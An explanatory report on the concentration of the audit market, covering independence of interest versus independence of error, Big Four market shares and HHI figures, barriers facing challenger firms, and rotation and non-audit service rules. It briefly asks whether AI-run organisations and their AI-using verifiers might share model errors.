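# Concentration of the Audit Market and the Scarcity of Independent Verifiers

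## What makes a verifier independent?

A company writes its own accounts. Shareholders, lenders and pension funds rely partly on those accounts when deciding whether to put money in or take it out, and hardly any of them can check the accounts themselves. The law therefore requires most sizeable companies to hire an outside firm each year to examine the accounts and say whether they are fair. This is called a statutory audit. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, together the Big Four) audit nearly all the largest listed companies, and they also sell consulting or tax work to many of them. A large company that wants an auditor with no other stake in its affairs may find only one or two.

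Organisations that use AI systems for most of their work could face a similar shortage of independent verifiers. Somebody has to check what they report, the checkers will probably use AI too, and only a few companies supply the underlying models. How closely this resembles the shortage in the audit market depends on what "independent" means, and people often confuse two meanings of the word. In this section, the reporter is the organisation whose reports need checking, and the verifier is whoever checks them. In a statutory audit, the company is the reporter and the audit firm is the verifier.

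Christensen et al. (2016) summarise auditing standards as requiring "reasonable assurance" that accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud big enough to change a reader's decision. Auditors do not certify that the accounts are correct. They sample transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and argue with managers over estimates such as the value of a doubtful debt. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) give five per cent as a common rule of thumb for the remaining risk of a wrong opinion, and know of no proposal for a lower threshold.

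### Who appoints the auditor, and who pays

Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a public company's shareholders formally appoint its auditor by a simple majority vote, normally at the meeting where the directors present the accounts. The directors can appoint the first auditor or fill an unexpected vacancy. Shareholders also set the auditor's fee or decide how to set it.

Stricter rules apply to a public interest entity (PIE), which in UK and EU law means a listed company, a bank or an insurer. A schedule of *Amendments to the Companies Act 2006* added a requirement that a PIE's audit committee, if it has one, must first recommend an auditor to the directors. An audit committee is made up of non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the business. It runs the choice of auditor and oversees the audit afterwards.

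The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) describes the problem that the committee exists to address. Owners want managers to run the company in the owners' interest but can see only part of what managers do. An outside auditor helps, but has to work with those same managers daily, so somebody must make sure that the auditor is still working for the owners.

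The audited company pays the audit fee and usually negotiates it with the audit firm. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants acknowledges in its current code (IESBA, 2025) that this arrangement creates a "self-interest threat" to independence and may also create an intimidation threat, but notes that users of accounts generally accept the practice. To limit the threat, the code bars audit fees that depend on the result. If one public interest entity supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two consecutive years, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five such years, it must resign unless there is a compelling public interest reason for it to continue, such as a lack of viable alternative firms.

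People disagree about how well audit committees represent a company's owners. The Competition and Markets Authority asked 35 companies in the FTSE 350, the index of the largest companies listed in London, for the papers from their latest auditor selection, and 24 supplied them. Twenty-three of these listed "fit", "cultural fit" or "chemistry" as a criterion, but only nine listed scepticism or a readiness to challenge managers. One winning firm scored low on "challenge and tension" but made up almost all the lost points on "culture and style", where the assessors had noted its good humour.

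Audit firms objected that 24 companies make a small sample, that an auditor has to be able to work with the people it audits, and that "fit" is too vague to prove a lack of independence. The first objection seems weak, given that the regulator had picked its 35 companies to be representative and the answers were nearly uniform. The third is stronger, because one committee asked under the heading "cultural fit" whether the audit partner would bring courage and integrity. Committees also do not seem to choose mainly on price, since the lowest bidder lost in 57% of the 229 contested selections with usable data. Still, a firm reading the committees' criteria could reasonably have concluded that getting on with management mattered at least as much as challenging it.

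Once an auditor is appointed, audit committees vary widely in how much time they spend overseeing it. Among 18 companies with reliable records, the average committee member spent 23 hours a year on the statutory audit and the average chair 35. Committee totals ranged from fewer than 20 hours to more than 400. Investors also complained to the regulator that some committees review the auditor mainly by asking the executives being audited. The shareholders' vote on reappointing the auditor is mostly a formality, though the regulator found an exception in 2018, when shareholders of the building-materials supplier SIG refused to reappoint Deloitte after the company admitted overstating its profits.

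### Why readers cannot easily judge an audit

Economists call an audit a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, so the buyer has to trust the seller. When an auditor approves the accounts and nothing goes wrong, the team may have worked hard and found everything in order, or it may have barely looked at accounts that happened to be sound. The reader sees the same short opinion either way. A collapse does not show whether the audit was good either, because a company can fail with honest accounts, and a clever fraud can get past a competent audit that promised only reasonable assurance. The auditor also decides how much work the job needs, so it can do too little, or do too much and charge for it.

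Audit committees see more than outside readers do, but how much more is disputed. PwC told the Competition and Markets Authority that an engaged committee can watch auditors challenge management and judge how well they do it. The regulator agreed that such committees are well placed to do this, but held that the auditor and management will always know more than the committee about the quality of the audit.

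There is no agreed definition of audit quality. The Competition and Markets Authority defined it by conduct: scepticism, objectivity, integrity, independence, and a willingness to challenge managers despite pressure to agree with them. Doxey and colleagues defend a definition based on accuracy, which regulators have called simplistic, and conclude that the quality of public company audits is higher than most people think. If an auditor does lazy work on sound accounts, the audit passes on accuracy but fails on conduct. Accuracy is what matters to an investor who wants to know about one year's accounts, but conduct is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to rely on the same auditor next year, when the accounts may not be sound.

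### Independence of interest and independence of error

Readers cannot inspect the verifier's work, so they ask instead whether the verifier had a reason to bias it. A verifier has independence of interest when it gains nothing from a favourable verdict. An auditor who lives on clients' fees never fully meets this standard, and the rules aim to keep the conflict of interest at a tolerable level.

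IESBA divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is the auditor's ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind directly, so in practice assessments of independence rely heavily on this third-party test. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC (2024)), issued separate guidance on applying the test when it revised its Ethical Standard.

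Four of the five threats on IESBA's list concern loyalty or pressure: a financial stake, advocacy for the client, long familiarity and intimidation. The fifth, self-review, arises when a firm evaluates its own earlier work. Non-audit services, such as consulting, tax and valuation work, can raise several of these threats at once. A firm that designed a client's accounting system would be judging its own design in the audit, and it might also fear losing the next consulting contract. The rules therefore bar or limit much of this work for audit clients.

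Independence of error is a different, statistical property. Let A be the event that the reporter gets an item wrong, and B the event that the verifier gets the same item wrong. The errors are independent if P(B|A) = P(B), meaning that the verifier is as likely to be wrong on items the reporter got wrong as on items overall. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items, or one in 400. Now suppose the verifier is still wrong on 5% of items overall, but on half of the items the reporter got wrong. Both are then wrong on 2.5% of items, or one in 40. Ten times as many errors go undetected, but testing the verifier alone would not reveal the difference because its overall error rate is the same.

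Separate people with nothing to gain can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works as well as its designers expect only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran the programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently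 at the same individual rates.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If so, hiring separate people would not be enough to remove the overlap. Using one of these programs to check another would have provided independence of interest but not independence of error.

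The reverse case comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the market so that auditors had an incentive to report accurately. Those auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants received false passes, and the plants cut their emissions. The main fault therefore seems to have been the auditors' incentive to misreport, rather than an inability to measure or a blind spot they shared with the plants. In a report, this kind of false reading looks the same as a shared mistake, because the verifier agrees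 with the reporter in both cases. But the remedies differ, since changing incentives made the auditors more truthful but would not have reminded Knight and Leveson's students about the 180 degrees.

Audit rules cover the Gujarat problem in detail but barely address the students' problem. This is clearest in IESBA's test for whether separate firms form a network, in which case each must be independent of the others' audit clients. Firms in a structure built for cooperation form a network if they share ownership, profits, branding or a significant part of their professional resources. But if they share only an audit method or manuals, and exchange no staff or client information, IESBA's code treats the shared resources as unlikely to be significant. Two firms could therefore use the same manual, with the same gap in it, and count as unrelated.

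The code warns accountants about groupthink and automation bias (trusting a system's output even when there is reason to doubt it), and it treats undue reliance on technology as a danger to objectivity. The self-review threat comes closest to addressing shared error, since a person who made a judgement is badly placed to spot what was wrong with it. But these provisions concern the judgement of a particular accountant or firm, and they do not require anyone to measure whether the auditor's mistakes coincide with the client's.

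Engineers who check safety-critical software define independence a little more broadly. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, treat technical independence as one of several dimensions of a software verifier's independence, and NASA separates technical, managerial and cost independence. NASA's reviewers found problems well into the operation of major projects such as the Space Shuttle, despite the efforts of the agency's best engineers, and NASA credits new tools and new perspectives with revealing them. This supports using verifiers who work differently from the engineers they check, in addition to reporting to someone else.

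### Two measures of concentration

Both kinds of independence get harder to buy when there are few suppliers. Two measures describe how few. The first is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The second, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of every firm's share. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 1 for a monopoly. Some regulators use percentages instead of fractions, which puts the maximum at 10,000. Three invented markets show the difference:

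| Market shares | Top four | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with 10% each | 40% | 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 |
| Four firms with 25% each | 100% | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |
| One firm with 70%, three with 10% each | 100% | 0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52 |

The top-four share is the same in the second and third markets, but the HHI is twice as high in the third. The HHI also matters for verification because it is the probability that two buyers choose the same supplier, if each chooses independently and at random in proportion to market share. In the third market, that probability is 52%.

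### Reporters and verifiers that run on AI

A verifier and the company it checks can make the same mistake if both rely on the same vendor's AI model, even if they have different owners and no business with each other beyond an ordinary fee. Model vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply foundation models, which are large, general AI models on which other companies build their own products. In an organisation run largely by AI, systems built on these models do most of the work, while a few people set goals and sign documents. For example, a trading company's AI agents might place the orders, book the invoices and draft the annual accounts. Its verifier, also short of human hours, might use AI to read the contracts and test the entries. If both use a model that tends to misread a certain kind of lease, the mistake can enter the accounts and then pass the check.

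## How concentrated is the audit market, and why do smaller firms stay small?

Before 1987, eight large international firms audited big companies in the UK. Two mergers in 1989 left six, and Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998 to form PwC, leaving five. In 2002 Arthur Andersen collapsed after failing to reveal false accounting at its client Enron, an American energy company. The Competition and Markets Authority counts four large firms from that year on. Mergers account for three of the four lost firms. No other firm has caught up with the Big Four since.

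### Market shares in the UK

In 2024, the latest full year with official figures, the Big Four earned 98% of the audit fees paid by FTSE 350 companies and did 87% of the audits, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). The rest went to challenger firms such as BDO and Grant Thornton, which are outside the Big Four but compete for listed clients. Twenty-nine FTSE 350 companies changed auditor during the year, all from one Big Four firm to another. No company left a Big Four firm for a challenger in 2023 either, though the FRC warns against reading too much into this, because few companies may have the opportunity to switch in any one year.

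| Firm | Share of FTSE 350 audits, 2024 | Share of FTSE 350 audit fees, 2024 | Fee share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 28% | 27% | 729 |
| EY | 23% | 23% | 529 |
| KPMG | 19% | 24% | 576 |
| Deloitte | 17% | 24% | 576 |
| All others | 13% | 2% | 4 at most |

Adding up the last column gives an HHI of about 2,410 out of a maximum of 10,000. Under the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The audit market passes that mark without having a dominant firm. If four firms split 98% of a market equally, the HHI is 4 × 24.5² = 2,401, so the real figure is almost as low as it can go while four firms hold that much. Moving a few points of market share from PwC to EY would make almost no difference to the HHI, and only a larger number of substantial firms would lower it much.

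The HHI based on fees implies about a 24% chance that two buyers choosing at random would pick the same audit firm. Based on the number of audits instead, the HHI falls to between 1,960 and 2,130, depending on how the challengers' 13% share is divided among them.

*Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) gives a more recent count for the largest companies, using figures from Adviser Rankings, which tracks who audits listed companies. In May 2026, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 FTSE 100 companies and EY audited 22, leaving three for all other firms.

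Mid-sized firms had done much better in the FTSE 250, the next 250 companies by size. They audited 43 of these in 2026, up from nine in 2016, and BDO alone went from two to 24. Including their three FTSE 100 clients, they audited 46 of the FTSE 350, or 13%. Their share had risen from 6% in 2020 but seems to have stalled, since the FRC found the same 13% for 2023 and 2024.

### Why audits and fees give different pictures

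The challengers have a much larger share of audits when every public interest entity (PIE) is counted. They did 40% of PIE audits in 2024, up from 22% in 2020, and since 2021 they have together done more than any single Big Four firm. Yet they earned only about 9% of PIE audit fees.

The gap arises because a few companies pay most of the fees. The Competition and Markets Authority found that in 2017 the 71 largest audit fees in the FTSE 350 made up 80% of the total, and the 80 smallest made up 1%. In 2024 the ten largest fees averaged about £42 million and made up 31% of the £1.37 billion total. Combining that total with the shares in the table gives a rough average fee of £4.4 million for a Big Four client in the FTSE 350 and £0.6 million for a challenger's client.

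High fees mostly reflect complicated audits, such as those of a bank or a group with subsidiaries in dozens of countries. Several audit firms told the Competition and Markets Authority that the FTSE 350 is really at least two markets. Perhaps 30 or 40 companies at the top have particularly complex audits, and a long tail of companies below them have simpler ones. The share of audits is the better guide for a company in the tail, because it shows how often similar companies hire a challenger. The share of fees is more informative for a global bank, because it gives most weight to companies like the bank.

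The rise from 22% to 40% also overstates how often challengers beat the Big Four in open competition, because the Big Four had decided to give up much of that work. *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the four had shed more than half of their UK-listed audit clients over two decades to concentrate on the most lucrative ones, while the market value of the companies they audited more than doubled. *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) described an intentional retreat from AIM, London's junior stock market. By mid-2026, BDO and PKF Littlejohn, another mid-sized firm, each had more listed clients than Deloitte or KPMG.

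Few of the challengers audit many PIEs. Forty firms audited at least one PIE in 2024, but only 16 of them did more than ten such audits. Only the Big Four and one other firm audited FTSE 100 companies.

### The United States and Europe

In the US, too, the Big Four's share depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. The Ohio Society of CPAs (2025) relayed figures from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), showing that the Big Four audited about 80% of the stock market by value at the end of 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives the same share in September 2026.

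The four firms' share is lower when measured by fees from all companies registered with the US securities regulator. *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), from Ideagen, a software company that collects audit data, puts it at 69% for the 2025 financial year and finds that it has stayed near 70% for two decades. Their share is lower still when measured by number of clients, at about 51% of registered companies in an older ranking in CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Is the Busiest Among the Public Company Audit Firms*.

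Among big companies, however, the US looks much like the UK. The Big Four audit roughly 90% of "large accelerated filers", companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). In 2022 they received 99.7% of audit fees from companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US companies, according to an Ideagen figure reproduced in Voronoi's *The Big Four Has a 99.7% Market Share on S&P 500 Audits*. But they audit no SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a business later.

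Some mid-sized American firms have grown quickly, but mostly by merging with one another. Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* shows that CBIZ gained a net 154 audit clients in 2025, more than any other firm. It took on 168 clients and lost 14, but 152 of the new ones came from Marcum, a firm it had merged with. Without them, its net gain would have been two. Baker Tilly had the next largest net gain, at 66, and 63 of those were former clients of its merger partner Moss Adams. Mergers like these could produce a firm big enough to compete for larger audits, but in the meantime they leave companies with fewer firms to choose from.

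Europe's audit market is similarly concentrated. The Big Four networks take 90% of audit fees across Europe's regulated stock markets, according to Ideagen's *2025 European audit trends report* (2025). The EU passed a major audit reform in 2014, partly to promote competition. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) finds that the market has since stayed concentrated, while the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly.

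### What keeps the challengers out of large audits

British challengers had many chances to win large clients in the 2010s but took few from the Big Four. New rules made companies invite bids for their audits more often, and FTSE 350 companies held at least 250 tenders between January 2013 and October 2018. The Competition and Markets Authority found that, of the companies that changed auditor, 92% moved from one Big Four firm to another, 5% moved from a challenger to a Big Four firm, and only 3%, or five companies, moved from a Big Four firm to a challenger. In 2017 the challengers had nine FTSE 350 clients between them.

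Size is part of the reason. The Big Four are international networks of national firms under one brand, so a multinational can hire one auditor for its business everywhere. Challengers' networks are smaller and may lack specialists in an industry or enough people for a very large team. Hardly anyone disputes that this rules them out of the most complex audits. Two of them, BDO and Grant Thornton, claimed only that they could audit all but the largest companies. RELX, the information and publishing group, could not invite Deloitte to bid and concluded that no firm outside the remaining "Big 3" was likely to manage an integrated audit.

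But many FTSE 350 audits are not that complex, and challengers had won hardly any of those either. The Competition and Markets Authority called this a "chicken and egg" problem. Companies often excluded challengers for lack of experience with similar clients, which they could get only by winning such clients. Mondi, a packaging and paper group, accepted in 2015 that Grant Thornton and BDO had the international coverage it needed. But each had only one FTSE 100 client and much weaker scores from the regulator's inspections, which counted against them.

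Mondi also worried that its audit fee would make up a significant part of a challenger's income and so might compromise the firm's independence. IESBA's rules address the same risk with a 15% threshold for fees from one client, which a small firm reaches sooner. A company can therefore have good reason to reject a small auditor, no matter how competent its staff are.

Experience counts for so much partly because an audit is a credence good. BDO argued that committees cannot easily measure quality, so they go by a firm's size and client list. It called these "false proxies" that are only weakly related to quality. BDO had an obvious interest in saying so, but the authority agreed that committees lacked objective information on the challengers' quality, and that this made it hard to justify appointing one.

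Several firms also said that if a company failed after a challenger's audit, its audit committee might have to defend its choice of auditor, whereas nobody would blame it for having chosen a Big Four firm. The authority found no clear evidence of this in the tender papers it reviewed, but it did hear of an audit committee that chose a challenger and was overruled after investors intervened. When the pub company JD Wetherspoon moved from PwC to Grant Thornton, an adviser suggested writing to its ten largest shareholders to explain the decision. None replied, which suggests that they minded less than the adviser had expected.

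Familiarity may also help the Big Four. In a survey by *Accountancy* magazine, 64% of FTSE 100 audit committee chairs had once worked for a Big Four firm. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the Big Four employ a disproportionate share of financial professionals, so any group of senior finance people will include many of their former staff. The survey did not compare how committees with and without Big Four alumni treat the same bidders, which would be needed to show favouritism.

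The challengers' poor prospects then discourage them from bidding. Companies invited them to fewer tenders than the Big Four, and they bid in a smaller proportion of those. They won about 10% of their bids, compared with about 30% for the Big Four. If each bid costs the same, a challenger pays for about ten bids to win one audit, while a Big Four firm pays for about three. The challenger must recover its higher cost from a fee that is usually smaller. If it wins, conflict rules may also stop it from selling the same company more profitable advisory work.

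A challenger that wants to expand anyway has to invest in software and hire experienced partners, who are hard to get. Grant Thornton told the authority that a partner's notice period could last two years. Mazars (now Forvis Mazars) said a partner it had wanted to recruit would have earned only a fraction of the usual income during a notice period that long.

Fines can also take a larger share of a smaller firm's audit fees. In recent cases the FRC's fines on Big Four firms had been 0.4% to 1.2% of the firm's UK audit fees for the year. Grant Thornton had paid fines of 1.8% and 2.5% for two breaches of independence rules, with no suggestion that the audits themselves had failed. In March 2018 it announced it would move away from bidding for FTSE 350 audits. The Competition and Markets Authority thought the challengers' general reluctance to bid was rational. It thought many of the obstacles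 on their side would shrink if they had a better chance of winning, because investing in larger audits would then be worth the money.

### Are these barriers, or the result of better quality?

KPMG rejected the word "barriers". It accepted that challengers may face hurdles of experience and reputation, but attributed these to firms competing for the best staff and improving their quality, implying that the Big Four are big because they are good. It added that such hurdles do not fit the Competition and Markets Authority's guidelines, which recognise intrinsic, strategic and regulatory barriers. The authority replied that the guidelines list the cost of acquiring a reputation as a natural barrier. They also cover the advantage of entering first in a market where newcomers need experience to compete.

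The authority's argument about definitions is stronger, because an advantage can be fairly won and still keep others out. KPMG's claim about quality deserves more weight, though, because a fair amount of evidence supports it. The authority cited American studies in which Big Four auditors were more likely to warn that a distressed client might not survive, yet gave fewer false warnings and missed fewer failures. It was unsure how well those findings apply to the UK, but the FRC also reports a continuing quality gap between the largest firms and others in the PIE market.

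American inspections also found a higher rate of serious deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton than at the Big Four. In 2024 PCAOB inspectors found such deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits they examined, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs. The rate for the six largest firms together was 26%, so the other two, BDO and Grant Thornton, must have had a combined rate above 26%. The gap may since have widened. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a rate of only 5% each for Deloitte and EY in the following year's inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog calls the size of the improvement astonishing and questions whether it is real.

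Even if the gap is real, it results partly from the challengers' size. *FRC says audit quality improving but consistency remains a challenge* (Scottish Financial News, 2026) reports that the regulator's latest annual review links the largest firms' better performance to differences in investment, governance and audit infrastructure. All of these cost money, and most of the money comes from large audits. The FRC likewise names scale, deeper expertise and access to investment as the reasons even the larger mid-sized firms struggle against the Big Four, and notes that the same happens in audit markets around the world. KPMG's claim that committees often choose the better firm is therefore compatible with the authority's claim that a challenger has little chance of becoming that firm.

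The years since 2019 fit this mixed explanation. BDO has 24 clients in the FTSE 250, which shows that a challenger can build a substantial business in simpler audits, at least while the Big Four concentrate on larger ones. But mid-sized firms still have only three FTSE 100 clients between them. Grant Thornton is trying to win large UK audits again after its retreat, as The Irish Times reported in *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation as it tries to win top-tier audits* (2026).

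## Why can a large company find so few eligible auditors?

An audit firm is eligible to audit a company if it can do the work and no conflict of interest bars it. Only the Big Four have the size and experience to audit the most complex companies, and conflicts and other constraints can rule out most of those four. Suppose a British multinational invites bids for its audit. Firm A has been the auditor for 20 years, so by law it must step down. Firm B prepares the group's tax returns, which an auditor may not do for its own client, and the company does not want to change tax advisers during a dispute. Firm C has no conflict, but it already audits two competitors and does not want to depend more heavily on one industry, so only Firm D is left.

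A company with a single bidder would also have trouble complying with the law. The Competition and Markets Authority notes in its 2019 study that the audit committee must present at least two firms to the board and justify its preference for one. FRC guidelines describe a typical tender as involving three or four firms.

### When a company has to change auditor

*Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Audit Regulation, sets a basic limit of ten years on how long an auditor can serve a public interest entity (PIE). The UK kept the regulation in amended form after leaving the EU. According to the FRC, UK law extends the limit to 20 years if the company holds a new tender after ten. The FRC can also extend the limit by up to two years if the company asks.

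An auditor that reaches the limit cannot audit the same company again for four years. In the EU version, given in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*, the ban also covers other members of the auditor's network within the EU. Companies with very old audit relationships got a transition period. *The maximum engagement period* (2019), a section of the UK's Companies Act, let an auditor whose first year with the company began before 17 June 1994 stay until the last financial year beginning before 17 June 2020.

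A company that trusts only the Big Four may still have four candidates at a ten-year tender, because the incumbent can bid again. At the 20-year point the incumbent can no longer bid, which leaves three at most. This explains RELX's "Big 3", since the requirements of its Dutch listing ruled out Deloitte, the incumbent.

Individual auditors must rotate as well. The Audit Regulation requires the partners responsible for a PIE's audit to leave it after seven years and stay away for at least three. The FRC's Ethical Standard is stricter for the lead partner, who must leave after five years and stay away for five. Changing the partners addresses some of the same concerns about familiarity as changing the firm, but it does not exclude a firm from the next tender.

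### What an auditor may not sell to its client

The Audit Regulation bans eleven kinds of non-audit service:

- most tax work, including tax advice
- taking part in the company's management or decisions
- bookkeeping and preparing accounts
- payroll
- designing or installing financial controls and financial IT systems
- valuations
- acting as general counsel, negotiator or advocate
- internal audit
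- work on financing and investment strategy
- promoting, dealing in or underwriting the company's shares
- certain personnel services, such as recruiting senior finance managers

Most of these would leave the auditor checking its own work or defending decisions it had helped to make. The UK has since tightened the approach by replacing its Ethical Standard's list of services banned for PIEs with a list of the only ones permitted, according to an accounting network's press release on PresseBox.

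The regulation also caps fees for permitted services. Once an auditor has sold such services to a group for three consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the group's average audit fee over the last three years. If the audit fees were £4 million, £5 million and £6 million, the cap is 70% of £5 million, or £3.5 million. Services required by law do not count towards the cap. Under guidance on the EU rule from KACR, the Czech chamber of auditors, a break of at least one year in the services keeps the cap from applying, but regulators can act if a company and its auditor fake the break by shifting fees between years.

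When the FRC revised its Ethical Standard in 2024, it moved reporting on the digital tagging of accounts from the list of services exempt from the cap to the list of capped services, according to ICAS's *FRC publishes Revised Ethical Standard 2024* (2024). A significant number of respondents raised matters of government policy, including the cap's possible effect on checks of companies' climate and sustainability information, and the FRC said it would pass these concerns to the government. The cap seems to matter less than the bans when a company chooses an auditor, since the Competition and Markets Authority found that the banned services were the main constraint in most cases.

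All these limits apply only to a company's current auditor. When the US securities regulator, the SEC, tightened its rules in 2000, it stated that the limits on services do not extend to companies a firm does not audit. The other three Big Four firms can therefore sell the company as much tax and consulting work as they like. As a result, conflicts can build up at every firm that might take over the audit, even if the rules keep the current audit free of them.

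### Why a conflict abroad counts

The ban on services covers the auditor and every member of its international network. If a network's Brazilian firm runs the payroll of a British company's Brazilian subsidiary, the network's British firm cannot become the company's auditor until the payroll work stops, even if none of its own staff have ever worked for the company. The two firms may have different partners, but they share a name, and a British auditor who criticised the payroll records would be criticising the network's own work.

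The rules differ in how much of the client's group they cover. According to a briefing by Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession, the EU ban extends to the company's parent and the businesses it controls within the EU. The UK ban covers a parent only if it is a UK company, but it covers subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

A wide network qualifies a firm to audit a multinational, but it also creates more places where a conflict could arise. For example, if a network has firms in 50 countries where the multinational operates, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing banned work for the local subsidiary, the probability of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

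### The American rule

In the US, the main independence rule for auditors of listed companies is Rule 2-01. Under the text published by the SEC (2021), an auditor is not independent if it cannot exercise objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it cannot. The SEC considers in particular whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, makes the auditor check its own work, puts it in the position of the client's manager or employee, or makes it an advocate for the client.

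The rule then lists ten banned services, which overlap heavily with the European list but do not include general tax advice. Five of the bans, including those on bookkeeping and valuation, do not apply if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to examine the results of the work. The client's audit committee must approve permitted services in advance, with a narrow exception for small amounts.

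| | UK rules for PIEs | SEC Rule 2-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum time for one firm | 10 years, or 20 with a tender after 10 | No limit |
| Maximum time for the lead partner | 5 years, then 5 away | 5 years, then 5 away |
| Banned services | Eleven kinds, plus anything not on the Ethical Standard's permitted list | Ten kinds |
| Cap on permitted services | 70% of the average audit fee | None |
| Whose services count | The whole network | The whole firm and its associated entities, including those abroad |

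An American company can therefore keep its auditor as long as the firm remains independent and is willing to stay. Conflicts at the other three firms make it hard to switch auditors, but they do not leave the company without one.

Until 2020, the American rule counted any sister company, meaning one under common control with the audit client, as part of the client. The SEC then narrowed the rule, and a sister company now counts only if both it and the client are material to the common owner, according to the National Law Review. The change particularly helps companies owned by large investment groups, because working for one small holding no longer has to disqualify an auditor from auditing another. Auditors must still pass the general test of what a reasonable investor would conclude about their independence.

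### Ending the conflicts before an appointment

A firm with a conflict can often still bid if it promises to give up the conflicting work, which companies and auditors call "cleaning". Before the tender, the company asks potential bidders what they sell to the group and works out which services would have to stop. One company told the Competition and Markets Authority that it had invited firms on the understanding that the winner would wind down its other services, and that this allowed it to choose the best auditor.

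The main difficulty is timing. Under the Audit Regulation, a firm may not provide any banned service to a company between the start of the financial year it will audit and the date of its audit report. For work on financial controls and IT systems, the ban begins a year earlier. To audit a company's 2029 calendar-year accounts, a firm would have to stop its tax work for the company by the end of 2028, and any work on the accounting system by the end of 2027. A company that starts looking for an auditor a few months before it needs one may find some firms already ineligible.

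Ending a firm's conflicting advisory work also means the company has to replace an adviser who knows its business. The Competition and Markets Authority heard of one company that had used a Big Four firm for advice over several years. The company did not think it feasible to switch advisers, so it left that firm out of the audit tender. Other committee chairs gave similar examples. The firm may hesitate too, because it could give up consulting fees and then not win the audit. The Big Four's average success rate in tenders is about 30%. The firm can wait until it wins before stopping the work, but only if enough time remains.

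### How often companies run short of bidders

The best evidence on this comes from the authority's 2019 study. The authority asked the audit firms about every tender they had been involved in since January 2013 and got details of 250 tenders by FTSE 350 companies. It also examined recent tenders at the 24 companies that answered its request for documents.

About 25% of the 250 tenders had fewer than three bidders. The authority called this an upper bound because it knew of cases where a firm had bid but left the tender out of its reply, so some bidders were not counted. In an analysis of 24 companies submitted by KPMG, five (21%) seem to have had a choice of only two firms. The agreement between the two sources is reassuring, but the KPMG sample is too small to settle the matter alone. On standard statistical assumptions, five out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 42%.

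Audit committee chairs generally told the authority that three bidders were enough for a competitive tender. Some were worried about having only two, though one FTSE 100 chair thought two gave a valid choice.

The authority described all five cases, with the names removed. In one, the company had to replace its auditor and excluded another firm partly because of potential conflicts. It invited five firms to bid, including at least one outside the Big Four. One declined because of the cost of bidding and a lack of staff, and another because winning would have increased its exposure to something omitted from the published version. The company doubted whether a third had enough capacity, and the authority counted it as having a choice of two firms.

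Another company also invited five firms, including its incumbent. Three declined because they could not confirm that they would be independent under the new EU rules. A third company invited five firms and three declined, but none of those three had been selling it non-audit services, so clearing up conflicts would not have changed their decisions.

In another case, a firm declined partly because it expected to have to give up auditing several pension schemes whose investments the company's group managed. A firm's other audits can therefore create a conflict, as consulting can. In the remaining case, the company ruled out one firm on independence grounds, considered the challengers incapable of the job and wanted to leave its incumbent. It was still happy with its two bidders and thought both very strong.

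The authority named companies with similar problems. Two firms withdrew from an audit tender at the transport group Go-Ahead because they provided services to the group and its subsidiaries. Deloitte had a conflict at the travel company Thomas Cook because it was already advising on tax.

#### Why the Big Four did not bid

The authority also asked firms why they had not bid in particular tenders. The Big Four and three challengers explained 155 cases in which a company had approached them, formally or informally, but they had not submitted a proposal. When the Big Four had received an invitation, they cited non-audit services about 57% of the time and no other reason more than about 10% of the time.

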